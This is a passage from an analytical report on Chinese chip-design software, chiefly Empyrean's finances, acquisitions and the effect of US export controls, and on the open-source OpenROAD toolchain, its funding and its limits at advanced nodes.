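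Empyrean is strongest in circuits that engineers draw largely by hand. Its Aether program does the same job as Cadence's Virtuoso, and its ALPS program simulates how the circuits behave. Analog chips have far fewer transistors than processors, and most use older manufacturing processes whose rules seldom change, so a new supplier has less to catch up on. Display panels were probably an even easier place to start, because their circuits sit on large sheets of glass and have much bigger features than a chip's, and because many of the largest panel makers are Chinese.

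Empyrean has since moved into software for memory chips. In August 2025 it launched what TrendForce's *Empyrean Reportedly Unveils China’s First Full-Process EDA Platform for Memory Chip Production* (2025) describes as the first complete Chinese tool set for Flash and DRAM chips.

Empyrean spent CNY 859 million on research and development in 2025, or 65% of its revenue, according to Quartr's *Empyrean Technology (301269) H2 2025 earnings summary*. Cadence spends 30% of its revenue, or about $1.6 billion, which is some 13 times as much as Empyrean. Empyrean had spent slightly more in 2024, CNY 868 million according to Quartr's *Empyrean Technology (301269) H2 2024 earnings summary* (2025), so the 2025 halt didn't prompt an immediate increase. In the first half of 2026, its spending rose by about 12%, to CNY 411 million.

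张 (2026), in *重磅收购！芯片EDA龙头华大九天*, reports that Empyrean made a net profit of CNY 26.9 million in the first nine months of 2026, after counting CNY 53 million in government subsidies. Without subsidies and other one-off items, it would have lost CNY 31 million.

### What the Entity List changed for Empyrean

The United States put Empyrean on the Entity List in December 2024. Since then, American companies have needed an export license to sell it design software, including software it might want to compare with its own. The listing doesn't ban purchases from Empyrean.

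The listing's main effect may be on companies outside China that worked with Empyrean. Before sharing process data with Empyrean, Samsung or TSMC would now have to check whether the data includes American technology that may not be sent to a listed company. Foreign customers may also worry about relying on a supplier under US restrictions. In February 2025, two months after the listing, the South Korean memory maker SK Hynix was reportedly reviewing its use of Chinese design software, according to DIGITIMES's *News tagged Empyrean Technology*. The report is also some of the better evidence that a major chipmaker outside China was using such software.

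Empyrean's growth slowed from 21% in 2024 to 8% in 2025, its first full year on the US list. The listing could explain some of the slowdown, but most of Empyrean's customers seem to be Chinese, and they have little reason to avoid a company because the United States has listed it.

### The other Chinese suppliers

Few of the other well-known Chinese companies compete directly with Empyrean, because most of them specialize in one part of the design flow.

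| Company | Main tools | Most advanced node and foundry approval | Ownership and finances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empyrean | Analog, memory, radio and display design; layout checking | 5 nanometers for analog, according to SemiWiki | Listed in Shenzhen; revenue of CNY 1.32 billion in 2025 and CNY 960 million in the first nine months of 2026 |
| Primarius | Transistor models, circuit simulation | Samsung approval at 3 and 4 nanometers for a circuit simulator, according to Primarius | Listed in Shanghai; announced plans in 2025 to buy into Actt, an IP supplier |
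| X-Epic | Code simulation, formal verification, emulation | Mostly independent of the node | Privately held |
| UniVista | Code simulation, emulation, test circuits, IP | Mostly independent of the node, except for its IP | Privately held when it began preparing to list in December 2025 |
| Xpeedic | Electromagnetic simulation of chips, packages and boards | Varies with the product | Privately held when its sale to Empyrean fell through in 2025 |
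| Semitronix | Test structures and software that help foundries find defects | Sells to foundries | Listed in Shenzhen |
| Qiyunfang | Circuit diagrams and circuit board layout | None needed, since it doesn't lay out chips | Owned by SiCarrier, an equipment maker with ties to Huawei |

Qiyunfang attracted attention for its link to Huawei when it launched its programs in October 2025. The programs are for designing circuit boards, so Chinese chip designers couldn't use them in place of the American tools they risk losing.

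UniVista's founders came from Synopsys, Cadence and other foreign suppliers. The company launched nearly 40 products in its first five years, according to EE Times China, as cited by TrendForce. It could grow quickly partly because it started in verification. Foundries don't have to approve programs that simulate a chip's code, so a start-up can sell one to a Chinese company designing for TSMC without needing anything from TSMC. This may be why several Chinese companies have entered verification, although it is also a large market.

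Foundry approval matters much more for tools that deal with layout and transistors. Samsung's approval of Primarius's simulator shows that a Chinese supplier can meet a foreign foundry's requirements on an advanced process, but the approval covers only one kind of tool, and Primarius wasn't on the Entity List. No Chinese supplier appears in TSMC's certification tables for its newest processes.

For most Chinese suppliers, approval from SMIC would be more useful. SMIC is one of Empyrean's leading customers, according to a broker's report summarized by CFi (2026), a Chinese financial news site. But a foundry can buy software for its own engineers without supporting it in the kits it gives to chip designers, so this doesn't show whether a customer could sign off a 7-nanometer chip for SMIC using only Empyrean's tools.

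### Where the Chinese design flow has gaps

China has at least one software supplier for each major step in designing a digital chip. The table shows what is known about the use of these suppliers' products, which is often very little.

| Step | Chinese suppliers | Evidence of use | Gap with the leading tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation and formal verification | UniVista, X-Epic | On sale; UniVista covers the whole step | Moderate |
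| Emulation | Yake Hongyu, S2C | On sale | Large enough for Empyrean to call it a weakness |
| Synthesis | Giga Design Automation; Easy-Logic for improving netlists | Nearly 100 companies have used Easy-Logic | Wide |
| Place and route | X-Times, Yifang Lianchuang, Giga Design Automation | Well-known Chinese designers have tested X-Times's tool | Wide |
| Extraction, timing and power sign-off | Empyrean, Phlexing | Huawei tested Phlexing's tools on a real chip | Probably widest at advanced nodes |
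| Physical verification | Empyrean | On sale for chips and display panels | Depends on which foundry's rules it can read |
| Analog layout and circuit simulation | Empyrean, Primarius | Regular commercial use | Smallest |

SemiWiki's claim that Empyrean supported a full 7-nanometer digital design flow in 2023 is hard to believe given Empyrean's own statements. *瞄准布局布线环节 国产EDA龙头华大九天1.49亿元参股芯行纪* (陈, 2026) reports that Empyrean bought a stake in X-Times in October 2026 to quickly add place-and-route software, which Empyrean called a key missing piece. A full digital flow would already have included a usable place-and-route tool. SemiWiki may have based the claim on individual programs, such as a timing optimizer, that could handle 7-nanometer data.

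Empyrean also said that Chinese suppliers had created place-and-route tools but still trailed the international level. A broker's report summarized by CFi (2026) likewise found that they had a low share of the place-and-route market and clearly trailed in technology. X-Times, founded in 2020, describes its AmazeSys program as the first that a Chinese company developed entirely by itself, and says that it works closely with China's main foundries. These are good signs, but a customer's test on one design is much less demanding than years of commercial use.

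Judging by its revenue, Easy-Logic seems to solve only a small part of the synthesis problem. It had revenue of CNY 32.3 million in 2025, according to the purchase announcement by Empyrean (华大九天), *关于对外投资暨收购奇捷科技（深圳）有限公司控制权的公告* (2026). If all of its nearly 100 customers had paid that year, the average would be about $45,000, compared with perhaps $50 million for a large customer's agreement with one of the American suppliers. Easy-Logic sells a useful extra tool for improving logic or changing it late in a project, and its customers could still use Synopsys's Design Compiler for the original synthesis.

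Sign-off is likely to remain the hardest part to replace, because a faulty check may go unnoticed until the chip comes back from the foundry. Chinese suppliers need measurements from many finished chips to show that their checks are reliable, and for China's most advanced processes those chips have to come from SMIC. Huawei can help because it designs many chips, though the tools it claimed to have in 2023 covered only the 14-nanometer node and older ones.

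Empyrean sees an opening in Huawei's LogicFolding, which divides a circuit between stacked layers of silicon. Its chairman, Liu Weiping, told the China Securities Journal (2026) that the method needs a tool chain built for it and that no part of the supply chain would change more than design software. Liu has an obvious commercial interest in saying so, but Synopsys and Cadence do have less of a head start in dividing logic freely between layers than in ordinary place and route, and they can't sell Huawei tools for it without an export license. Each layer of a stacked chip still needs synthesis, routing and timing checks, so Chinese suppliers' existing weaknesses in those areas would still matter.

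### China's share of its own market

Chinese suppliers probably had between 10% and 20% of China's design software market in 2024. The published estimates are hard to compare because some cover all Chinese suppliers, others cover only Empyrean, and several give only the foreign share.

| Source of the estimate | Chinese share | How it was reached |
|---|---|---|
| TrendForce | Over 10% by 2024 | Projection of China's self-sufficiency |
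| EE Times China | Under 20% | What remains after over 80% for the three main suppliers |
| Caixin | 10–20% in 2024 | What remains after 80–90% for the three |
| Xinhua | Under 30% | What remains after "more than 70 percent" for the three |
| SemiWiki | 14% in 2023, up from 7% in 2020 | Secondhand, citing the Financial Times |
| SemiWiki | 6% in 2023, for Empyrean alone | Secondhand |

The shares based on what remains are upper limits, because other foreign companies, such as Keysight, also sell design software in China.

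SemiWiki attributes both the 6% and the 14% to Empyrean, but they can't both be right for the same year. The 14% was most likely the combined share of all Chinese suppliers. The doubling since 2020 also matches the headline of Liang and Lin's article, *China's domestic EDA market share doubled*, which is about Chinese suppliers in general.

Empyrean's revenue offers a partial check. EE Times China put China's market at $1.52 billion in 2023 and expected it to pass $2.5 billion in 2025. Empyrean's share would have been about 9% in 2023 and 7% in 2025. *国产 EDA 并购潮涌，AI+先进制程驱动“芯片之母”崛起* (吴 and 胡, 2025), a report by the broker China Galaxy Securities, forecast a market of CNY 22.2 billion in 2026, growing at 20% a year. That implies CNY 18.5 billion in 2025, which again gives Empyrean 7%. Caixin's much larger estimate of $3.75 billion for 2024 would give it less than 5%. All these shares are slightly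 too high, because Empyrean's revenue includes some sales abroad.

If the first two market estimates are right, Empyrean lost share in China between 2023 and 2025 even though its revenue grew by 31%. Other Chinese suppliers may have gained some of that share. But a rapid move away from American tools would probably have increased the largest domestic company's share.

Revenue shares probably understate how widely Chinese engineers use domestic software, because Chinese tools tend to be cheaper. *Empyrean's EDA acquisitions could give Korean chip designers cheaper tools* (Li, 2026) suggests that even South Korean customers might benefit from the lower prices. A company may also do most of its work with Cadence's tools and pay a little for a Chinese one as a backup, which leaves it better prepared for another American halt to sales than its spending suggests. Revenue shares can also overstate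 use, since a state-owned customer may buy Chinese software to meet a purchasing target and hardly use it.

### Buying the missing tools

In March 2025 Empyrean announced it would buy all of Xpeedic for shares and cash. Xpeedic's tools simulate electrical effects in packages and circuit boards as well as chips, so the deal would have taken Empyrean into a field that matters for chips made of several pieces of silicon. Synopsys had similar reasons for buying Ansys. On July 9 Empyrean dropped the deal because the two sides couldn't agree on key terms, according to TrendForce's *Chinese EDA Consolidation Falters as Empyrean Drops Xpeedic Acquisition* (2025).

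Disagreement over price or control is enough to explain why the merger was called off. The United States had withdrawn its restrictions on design software a week earlier, which might have made a merger seem less urgent, but there is no evidence that this changed either side's mind.

The stock market makes such disagreements more likely. At the end of October 2026, investors valued Empyrean at CNY 47 billion, about 36 times its 2025 revenue. The owners of a promising start-up can hope for a similarly high valuation if they list it, so they have less reason to accept an offer from Empyrean. Primarius, Empyrean and Semitronix listed in 2021 and 2022. UniVista filed for pre-listing guidance, the first formal step toward a Chinese listing, on December 26, 2025.

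After the Xpeedic deal failed, Empyrean mostly bought smaller stakes. It announced three investments in digital tools within four weeks in October and November 2026.

| Company | What it makes | Price | Empyrean's stake afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-Times | Place-and-route software | CNY 149 million | 6.9% |
| Yake Hongyu | Emulation hardware | CNY 150 million, plus a 7.78% stake in S2C | 15.7% |
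| Easy-Logic | Software for improving logic | CNY 219 million | 73.9% |

The cash adds up to CNY 518 million, or about 60% of what Empyrean spent on research in 2025. The Yake Hongyu investment is meant to lead to a merger between Yake Hongyu and S2C, another maker of hardware for testing chip designs, according to 每日经济新闻's *华大九天：拟以1.5亿元及所持思尔芯7.78%股权增资亚科鸿禹* (2026). Empyrean had first planned to enter this field by putting CNY 91 million into an investment fund, but it dropped that plan in favor of direct investment, as 金融界's *华大九天(301269.SZ)：终止投资中湾聚芯基金* (2026) reported on the same day.

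Easy-Logic is the only one of the three companies that Empyrean would control. It already owned about 23% and agreed to buy another 50.4% from the founder, though the two sides hadn't signed the contract when Empyrean announced the deal on November 1. The price is US$32.9 million, according to *China's Empyrean Tech targets digital EDA gaps with US$32.9 million Easy-Logic acquisition* (Li, 2026). That price values all of Easy-Logic at about CNY 435 million, or 13 times its 2025 revenue. Easy-Logic lost CNY 19.4 million in 2025 and another CNY 5.9 million in the first nine months of 2026.

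Sina Finance's *华大九天的EDA拼图* (2026) questions whether Empyrean can buy a working tool chain this way. Customers want programs that read each other's data, receive updates together and come with one support team. Empyrean owns 6.9% of X-Times, which isn't enough to make it share its source code or change its release schedule. Empyrean also owns 7.1% of Yifang Lianchuang, which is developing its own place-and-route software. Empyrean says the two companies' work will be complementary, but they may just as easily compete for the same customers.

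Empyrean has even less control over some of its indirect investments. In 2024 it committed CNY 100 million to a CNY 500 million fund for design software companies. The fund's manager appoints four of the five members of the investment committee, and a deal needs only four votes, so the manager can invest over Empyrean's objection.

The criticism is reasonable, although minority stakes have some advantages. Empyrean can back two attempts at a difficult program for much less than the price of buying both companies. It can also buy more of a company once its software is proven, as it did with Easy-Logic. American suppliers grew mainly through full takeovers, but they had far more money and could usually offer sellers a better exit than a stock market listing.

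Small stakes may also be safer under American rules. If BIS lets the suspension of its affiliates rule end on January 10, 2027, the Entity List's restrictions would extend to Easy-Logic once Empyrean owned 73.9% of it. Easy-Logic has customers outside China and a research center in Hong Kong, so it could lose American supplies and some foreign business. X-Times would stay outside the rule unless Empyrean and other listed parties together owned at least 50% of it.

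### Whether US controls sped up substitution

Many investors and analysts in China believe the American controls have helped domestic suppliers. The May 2025 halt showed every Chinese chip designer that it could lose its tools without warning. 吴 and 胡 cite the halt as one reason they think demand for Chinese software is now firm. EE Times China reported in December 2025 that use of Chinese tools was spreading from 28-nanometer designs toward 14-nanometer ones.

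The opposing argument is that China was replacing foreign design software anyway. The state supported Panda in the 1980s and Empyrean from 2009, long before the United States restricted sales to Huawei. Empyrean's revenue grew by 40% in 2021, 38% in 2022, 27% in 2023, 21% in 2024 and 8% in 2025, according to Stock Analysis' *Empyrean Technology Income Statement* (2026). Growth slowed every year while American controls broadened. Some slowing is normal as a company gets bigger, but these figures show no clear acceleration.

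The halt came at the end of the first half of 2025, so half-year figures allow a closer comparison. The table draws on Quartr's *Empyrean Technology (301269) H1 2024 earnings summary* (2025), and its second-half figures are each year's total minus the first half.

| Period | Empyrean's revenue | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2024 | CNY 444 million | +10% |
| Second half of 2024 | CNY 779 million | +29% |
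| First half of 2025 | CNY 502 million | +13% |
| Second half of 2025 | CNY 823 million | +6% |
| First half of 2026 | CNY 566 million | +13% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | CNY 394 million | +30% |

Empyrean's revenue grew more slowly in the six months after the halt than in the six months before it. In the third quarter of 2025, the first full quarter after the restrictions ended, revenue rose only 1.2%, according to Quartr's *Empyrean Technology (301269) Q3 2025 earnings summary* (2025). Contracts that customers rushed to sign with Empyrean in June should have begun to add to its revenue by then.

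Empyrean's revenue mix also weakens the case for rapid substitution. Its software sales fell by 1.6% in 2025, to CNY 1.075 billion, while revenue from technical services rose by 75%, to CNY 201 million. Services accounted for all of the growth in its main business. They can include adapting tools to a foundry's process, which may lead to software sales later, but they require more staff per yuan of revenue than software does. Software sales grew again in the first half of 2026, by 4.9%.

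Substitution could still be happening with a delay. A design team needs a year or more to test a new tool on older projects before relying on it, and a customer with a three-year Synopsys contract has little reason to pay for a replacement right away. If so, the halt should have begun to affect Empyrean's sales in 2026, and the 30% jump in the third quarter would be an early sign. The broker's report in CFi's November summary described the jump as evidence that substitution was ahead of expectations.

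But part of the jump comes from comparing the quarter with a very weak one. Over the two years from the third quarter of 2024, Empyrean's revenue grew by an average of about 15% a year. The same broker's report also attributes the strong quarter to demand for AI chips, which has raised sales at Synopsys and Cadence too. Revenue in a single quarter can change a lot when a few large customers sign contracts a month earlier or later.

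Empyrean's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was 29% higher than in the same months of 2024. Cadence's forecast implies that its revenue in China will grow by 30–40% between 2024 and 2026. A stronger yuan would raise Empyrean's growth in dollars by a few percentage points, but the two companies have been growing at similar rates. Chinese customers were therefore spending more on Chinese tools without spending less on Cadence's.

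Synopsys lost about $218 million of revenue in China in fiscal 2025. Empyrean's revenue rose by about $14 million in 2025, so it can't have gained more than a small part of what Synopsys lost. Some of the rest may have gone to Cadence or to smaller Chinese suppliers, and some was for IP to be used in chips that designers had postponed.

The halt therefore seems to have done little for Empyrean's sales in the first year, though it may have persuaded more customers to start testing its tools. The 2019 restrictions on Huawei probably did more to speed up the replacement of American tools. X-Times, X-Epic, UniVista and Easy-Logic's present company all date from 2020 or early 2021, soon after Huawei lost access to American software. The restrictions were not the only cause, since generous state funds and a new stock market for technology companies in Shanghai also encouraged start-ups in those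 years. But Huawei needed replacements at once and had the engineers to help develop them, while customers that got their American tools back after six weeks could wait.

Even the more optimistic forecasts imply that market share will change slowly. The broker's report in CFi's October summary forecasts that Empyrean's revenue will reach CNY 1.6 billion in 2026 and CNY 2.6 billion in 2028. If China's market grows 20% a year from 吴 and 胡's figure of CNY 22.2 billion, it will be worth about CNY 32 billion by 2028, and Empyrean's share would rise from 7% to 8%.

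## OpenROAD and open-source chip design

OpenROAD is free software for laying out digital chips. Its source code is public, so a US order to Synopsys or Cadence doesn't stop Huawei from downloading it. Engineers have used it to design hundreds of chips, nearly all for 130- and 180-nanometer processes, which were new around 2000. Its developers report tape-outs on processes as advanced as 12 nanometers.

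### A layout in 24 hours without human help

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, launched OpenROAD in June 2018. A team led by the University of California San Diego received $17.2 million over five and a half years, according to UC San Diego's *Open-source Semiconductor Chip Design Tool Celebrates Success*. Andrew Kahng, the professor who leads the project, said that a single copy of a design tool can cost up to $1 million a year, so people can't easily try out their ideas. Some Defense Department researchers had this problem. Kahng and Spyrou's *The OpenROAD Project* describes the goal as generating a manufacturable layout from a chip's code in 24 hours, without human involvement.

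The university says the team succeeded, and the tool does produce layouts that foundries accept. But the 24 hours start when the code is finished, which leaves out verification, usually the largest part of a project. A commercial team also repeats the layout many times, mostly to make the chip faster, smaller or more power-efficient, because a layout made in one day may follow every rule and still be too slow to sell.

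The budget was tiny by the industry's standards. Cadence spends $17.2 million on research and development about every four days.

### The tools at each step

OpenROAD covers the middle of the design process, and separate open-source programs do the rest. *Using Open Source EDA Tools in ASICs for HEP* (Freitas, Guimarães and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical combination, which was used for particle physics chips. The table adds details from OpenROAD's documentation and from the program of LibreCores' September conference, *ORConf 2026* (2026).

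| Step | Open tools | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Synthesis | Yosys and ABC | Larger circuits; Yosys can't read some designs' code |
| Equivalence checking | kepler-formal, among others | Little track record |
| Placement | OpenROAD, including RePlAce for gates and Hier-RTLMP for large blocks | Few published tests at advanced nodes |
| Clock network and routing | OpenROAD, including TritonRoute | Somewhat higher power |
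| Extraction and timing | OpenRCX and OpenSTA, both part of OpenROAD | No TSMC certification at the newest nodes |
| Physical verification | KLayout or Magic for the rules, Netgen for the connections | Few foundries supply rule decks |
| Analog design | Xschem, Ngspice and Magic | Engineers do almost all the layout by hand |

The most serious gaps in the open-source tools are in physical verification and timing sign-off. KLayout could check a 2-nanometer layout only with a foundry-approved rule deck. The timing tools may calculate correctly, but few companies have compared the tools' predictions with measurements of finished chips.

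In analog design, Freitas and colleagues used open-source tools to lay out an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. Its simulated frequency reached 2.65 gigahertz. The commercial tools placed matching devices symmetrically without help, but with the open tools the engineers had to do this by hand and needed more rounds of adjustment. The paper gives no figures for a commercial version of the oscillator, so it shows that the open tools can lay out such a circuit but not how much quality is lost by using them.

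### Open process design kits

A free layout tool is useless for manufacturing without a foundry's files, known as a process design kit. Three foundries have published kits that anyone can download without signing a confidentiality agreement. Google and the American foundry SkyWater released the first in 2020, for SkyWater's 130-nanometer process. GlobalFoundries, another American company, followed with a 180-nanometer kit in 2022. IHP, a German research institute that also makes chips, published the third, for its 130-nanometer process.

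No foundry has published the design kit for a leading-edge process. The design rules and transistor models in a kit reveal the process's capabilities and weaknesses, which TSMC's competitors would like to know. Little about a 130-nanometer process is still secret. Publishing a kit would also make it hard for a foundry to choose its customers, and TSMC still decides who may see its 7-nanometer kit. Some of the files in these kits are in the tool suppliers' own formats, and the foundry may have no right to publish them all.

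A foundry would also gain little from publishing such a kit. Hobbyists and students can share a 130-nanometer production run for perhaps a few hundred to ten thousand dollars each, but a set of masks at the leading edge costs about $40 million. Anyone who can pay that can also sign a confidentiality agreement to get the kit.

OpenROAD's developers have signed such agreements. Their documentation lists confidential kits for GlobalFoundries' 12- and 55-nanometer processes, Intel's 16- and 22-nanometer processes and TSMC's 65-nanometer process. They use these kits to test OpenROAD against commercial tools. They can't share the files that adapt OpenROAD to these processes, so a company with its own access to a kit has to write them again.

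Researchers who want to work on newer transistors without a foundry's permission use design kits for manufacturing processes that don't exist. Nangate45 imitates a 45-nanometer process, and ASAP7 imitates a 7-nanometer one. *The Future is Open (and AI-Assisted)* (Liu, 2026) reports that speakers at an industry conference in July 2026 announced a research kit for 2-nanometer nanosheets, the kind of gate-all-around transistor that TSMC's N2 process uses. Researchers can use such a kit to develop a routing method and publish every file so that others can repeat the work. But they can't test whether a chip's predicted speed is right, because the chip can't be manufactured.

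### How open tools compare with commercial ones

Published comparisons are scarce partly because the suppliers' licenses forbid them. In *Intro, Logistics, and OpenROAD*, Kahng (2026) tells his students they may not benchmark the commercial tools, share the tools' output or upload a user guide to ChatGPT. Some researchers publish comparisons anyway, often without naming the commercial tool.

| Source and design | Process or stage | Open tools relative to commercial ones |
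|---|---|---|
| Freitas and colleagues, noise filter | IHP 130 nanometers, finished layout | 2.1 times the area, 3.3 times the power |
| Freitas and colleagues, control circuit | IHP 130 nanometers, finished layout | 1.5 times the area, 2.2 times the power |
| *ForgeEDA*, 16 designs | After synthesis only | 1.8 times the area, 1.2 times the delay |
| Kahng, AI accelerator | GlobalFoundries 12 nanometers, placement of large blocks only | 3% less area, 7% less power |

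Freitas and colleagues compared an open flow with Cadence's Genus, Innovus and Tempus on a control circuit and a noise filter. Their abstract gives the comparison only for the control circuit, where the open flow trailed Cadence's by less. On the noise filter, the open flow used 32% more gates, and its gates were larger on average. Both versions met the 50-megahertz target, but a 130-nanometer chip can reach that speed easily, so the result is weak evidence of how fast a chip from either flow could run.

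*ForgeEDA* (2025), a paper about a collection of chip designs for research, compared Yosys with Synopsys's Design Compiler on 20 designs. Yosys failed on four because it couldn't read their code, so the averages in the table cover only the other 16. A company would probably care more about the four failures than about the averages.

Synthesis seems to cause more of the gap than layout does. *Toward Sustainable and Transparent Benchmarking for Academic Physical Design Research* (2026) tested six combinations of open and commercial tools on an encryption circuit, split between two stacked layers of a 45-nanometer research process. Replacing commercial synthesis with Yosys noticeably increased power. Replacing the commercial clock network and routing with OpenROAD's increased power modestly and left more violations to fix. The test covered only one small circuit, but the result agrees with *ForgeEDA*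 that the open tools are weakest at synthesis, the step that Synopsys dominates.

The last row of the table shows that an open tool can outperform a commercial one at a single step. Kahng's group placed the 760 large blocks of an AI accelerator once with the open tool Hier-RTLMP and once with a commercial program. The slowest path missed its deadline by 0.085 nanoseconds with Hier-RTLMP and by 0.370 nanoseconds with the commercial program. The group developed Hier-RTLMP and chose the example, so a typical result could well be less favorable to the tool.

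Part of the gap comes from settings rather than the tools. Kahng also describes a program that ran OpenROAD hundreds of times on a small processor design, with different settings each time. Compared with the default settings, the best result used 45% less power and had a 23% shorter clock cycle. A 45% saving would cut the control circuit's power from 2.2 times the commercial figure to about 1.2 times. Engineers can tune commercial tools too, but hundreds of simultaneous runs may require hundreds of paid licenses, while OpenROAD requires none.

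Run times are harder to compare. Freitas and colleagues planned to measure them but published no figures. Kahng reports that a version of OpenROAD's placement program that runs on graphics processors placed a design with 827,000 gates in 32 seconds, compared with 387 seconds for the original. Both programs are open-source, so this is not a comparison with commercial software.

### Chips made with OpenROAD

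OpenROAD's documentation counts over 600 tape-outs in the SkyWater 130-nanometer and GlobalFoundries 180-nanometer processes. It attributes them to shared production runs organized by Efabless, an American company that closed in 2025. The total is probably higher by now. The count doesn't show how many of the chips worked.

The tape-outs at newer nodes are few but more informative. A University of Michigan group used OpenROAD to build the encryption circuit, processor and temperature sensor of a 16-nanometer chip it sent to Intel, according to The OpenROAD Project's *2023 has been a year of rapid expansion and innovation*. Both Kahng and the university report tape-outs down to 12 nanometers. OpenROAD has therefore handled modern finFET transistors, but 12 nanometers is several generations behind N2.

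Kahng says that designers also use OpenROAD for estimates at nodes down to 2 nanometers. A team can quickly lay out a rough version to see whether an idea is likely to fit, then do the real layout with commercial tools. Google has connected OpenROAD to XLS, its program for generating chip code, to get this kind of feedback.

In Germany, a government-funded project called VE-HEP chose OpenROAD to study whether open tools could produce trustworthy security hardware, according to The OpenROAD Project. VE-HEP taped out the third update of its chip design in December 2023. Its engineers can check the design software for hidden weaknesses as well as the design itself, while Synopsys's customers can't inspect the software they use.

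### Who pays for the work

DARPA stopped funding OpenROAD at the end of 2023. By then Precision Innovations, a San Diego company founded in 2019 by Tom Spyrou, was doing most of the programming and user support. The company has since relied on customers who pay for support (The OpenROAD Project, *OpenROAD in 2024*, 2025).

Efabless was equally important on the manufacturing side. It combined many small designs into one production run so that they shared the cost of masks, and Google paid for some of the runs. UC San Diego's article cited Efabless's 500 tape-outs as a sign of OpenROAD's success. Efabless shut down in early 2025 after failing to raise more money, leaving some customers waiting for chips they had paid for.

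The closure interrupted open chip design but didn't end it. The process kits stayed public, and volunteers took over OpenLane, the OpenROAD-based flow that Efabless had maintained, under the name LibreLane. Tiny Tapeout, which packs many small designs onto one chip, has a 2026 run whose name, SKY 26b, suggests it uses SkyWater's process. The designs on that run include a digital clock and a game of Pong.

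In July 2026, Siemens agreed to buy Precision Innovations. Siemens said it wanted the company's software for planning chips early in a project, which fits the way designers use OpenROAD at advanced nodes. The Chinese trade site e-works saw another motive, arguing in *西门子收购Precision Innovations背后的EDA生态观察* that Siemens could now offer an open base with paid support, unlike Synopsys and Cadence. The companies expected to complete the deal by the end of September, according to Design & Reuse's *Siemens to acquire Precision Innovations to expand AI-powered system-on-a-chip design exploration*. They don't appear to have announced that it closed, though it may have closed quietly.

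Siemens can't take back the OpenROAD code already published, because its standard BSD license lets anyone copy, change and sell the software, and nobody can revoke the license for those copies. But the license also lets Siemens keep its own improvements secret. If Siemens moved Spyrou's engineers to a closed product, the public version would lose its most experienced developers. Spyrou (2024) described their company as OpenROAD's principal industrial developer, so they would be hard to replace.

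The OpenROAD Initiative, a nonprofit founded in 2023, oversees the project. When Google (2026) joined as a principal member in August, it said the Initiative would make sure that no single company had outsized control over the code. Antmicro (2026), an engineering company that has worked on OpenROAD for years, joined in July. It said it develops and maintains the tools with fellow members Google, Precision Innovations and UC San Diego. The US National Science Foundation also supports the Initiative.

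OpenROAD has more backers than it did in 2024, but their reasons for staying differ. Google gets cheaper experiments, and the university gets research. Neither depends on OpenROAD to sell chips, so either could leave without much harm to itself.

### Why export controls don't cover published code

US export rules generally don't apply to published software, meaning software that anyone can get and is free to pass on. Source code on an open website under OpenROAD's license normally qualifies, so it doesn't need an export license from BIS, even if the person downloading it works for a company on the Entity List. Some encryption software is an exception.

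The rule is partly practical, since a government can't choose who reads a public website. It also reflects constitutional limits. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a US appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

The letters of May 2025 therefore wouldn't have stopped anyone in China from downloading OpenROAD. The 2022 control on software for gate-all-around chips has the same limit. If researchers extend OpenROAD to the new 2-nanometer research kit and publish the result, the published software could do what that control describes and still fall outside it.

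The exemption covers only the code itself. An American company still needs an export license to send Huawei unpublished improvements or controlled technical information, so paid support could require one even when the software is free. A closed Siemens product based on OpenROAD would come under the ordinary export rules, and a foundry's confidential design kit doesn't become public just because an open tool can read it. Separate rules limit how Americans may help China's advanced chip factories, even with items that the export rules don't otherwise cover.

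Congress or BIS could try to narrow the exemption. In 2023 several members of Congress urged the Commerce Department to restrict American cooperation with China on RISC-V, an open standard for processors. A similar restriction on design software could discourage joint work, but it couldn't remove the copies of OpenROAD already in China.

Chinese researchers use this freedom openly. A Tsinghua University group has built an OpenROAD-based design flow for stacked chips, according to Kahng. An employee of ISCAS, a software institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, sits on the governing board of CHIPS Alliance, an open-hardware organization, alongside people from Google, Microsoft and AMD.

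China also has its own open project, iEDA, developed by researchers at Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and several other institutes. It does many of the same tasks as OpenROAD, from planning the layout to routing and timing. Its developers reported in 2023 that they had taped out three chips with it, on 110- and 28-nanometer processes, the largest with 1.5 million gates. Chinese students can combine its timing tool with Yosys, which began in Austria, without anyone's permission.

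The Chinese project iEDA makes the supply of open-source chip design tools safer. If American developers stopped publishing, iEDA's engineers could keep working from their own code and every version of OpenROAD already published. Cooperation also helps both sides, since developers in San Diego can use improvements published in Shenzhen.

Open research could be useful to Huawei, which still lacked mature tools for its LogicFolding method in May 2026. The 2026 benchmarking paper also tests open software on a circuit split between stacked layers, though the circuit is much smaller than Huawei's and the manufacturing process is hypothetical.

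### Where open tools could replace the three suppliers

Open-source tools can already replace commercial ones in teaching. UC San Diego says that tens of thousands of students have used OpenROAD, and Precision Innovations (2024) expected more than 2,800 in one Indian training program. Students can read the code, change it and keep the results without a license server or confidentiality agreement. Graduates will still have to learn Synopsys's or Cadence's tools for most jobs, but the underlying ideas are the same. A US order that cut off Chinese universities from commercial tools would inconvenience them but not stop them from training chip designers.

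For older nodes, whether open tools are worth using depends on the chip. Suppose digital logic accounts for 50 cents of a chip's manufacturing cost, and open tools make that logic 50% larger. Each chip then costs 25 cents more. If the company avoids paying $1 million a year for one license, open tools are cheaper as long as it makes fewer than 4 million chips a year. A maker of specialized sensors might accept the larger chip. A maker of cheap chips that sell by the hundred million wouldn't, and neither would a company whose product runs on a small battery and can't use twice the power.

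A Chinese company that had lost the American tools would face a different choice. It could use open software and accept a larger chip, but it could also keep using an old copy of an American tool or buy from Empyrean or another Chinese supplier. For simple digital chips at 28 nanometers or above, open software adds another fallback and probably limits how much the Chinese suppliers can charge. Open software helps less with analog chips, which make up much of the demand at older nodes and are where Empyrean is already strong.

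Open tools can't currently replace the three suppliers' software at the leading edge. The open tools aren't certified for N2, have no public design kit to work from and have no record of tape-outs below 12 nanometers. Design size is another obstacle, since AMD's MI455X has tens of thousands of times as many transistors as iEDA's largest reported chip. Large companies can use OpenROAD to explore ideas and buy fewer commercial licenses, but they still need PrimeTime and Calibre, or certified alternatives, before they pay for masks.

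The open tools may improve quickly. OpenROAD had 176 contributors by spring 2026, up from about 120 two years earlier. AI agents have also begun to edit its code, and in one experiment their changes cut the power consumption of the resulting designs by up to 19.4%. Better code can close the gap with commercial tools in synthesis and placement, where anyone can measure progress on public designs, but it can't supply a foundry's confidential rules or measurements of its finished chips.

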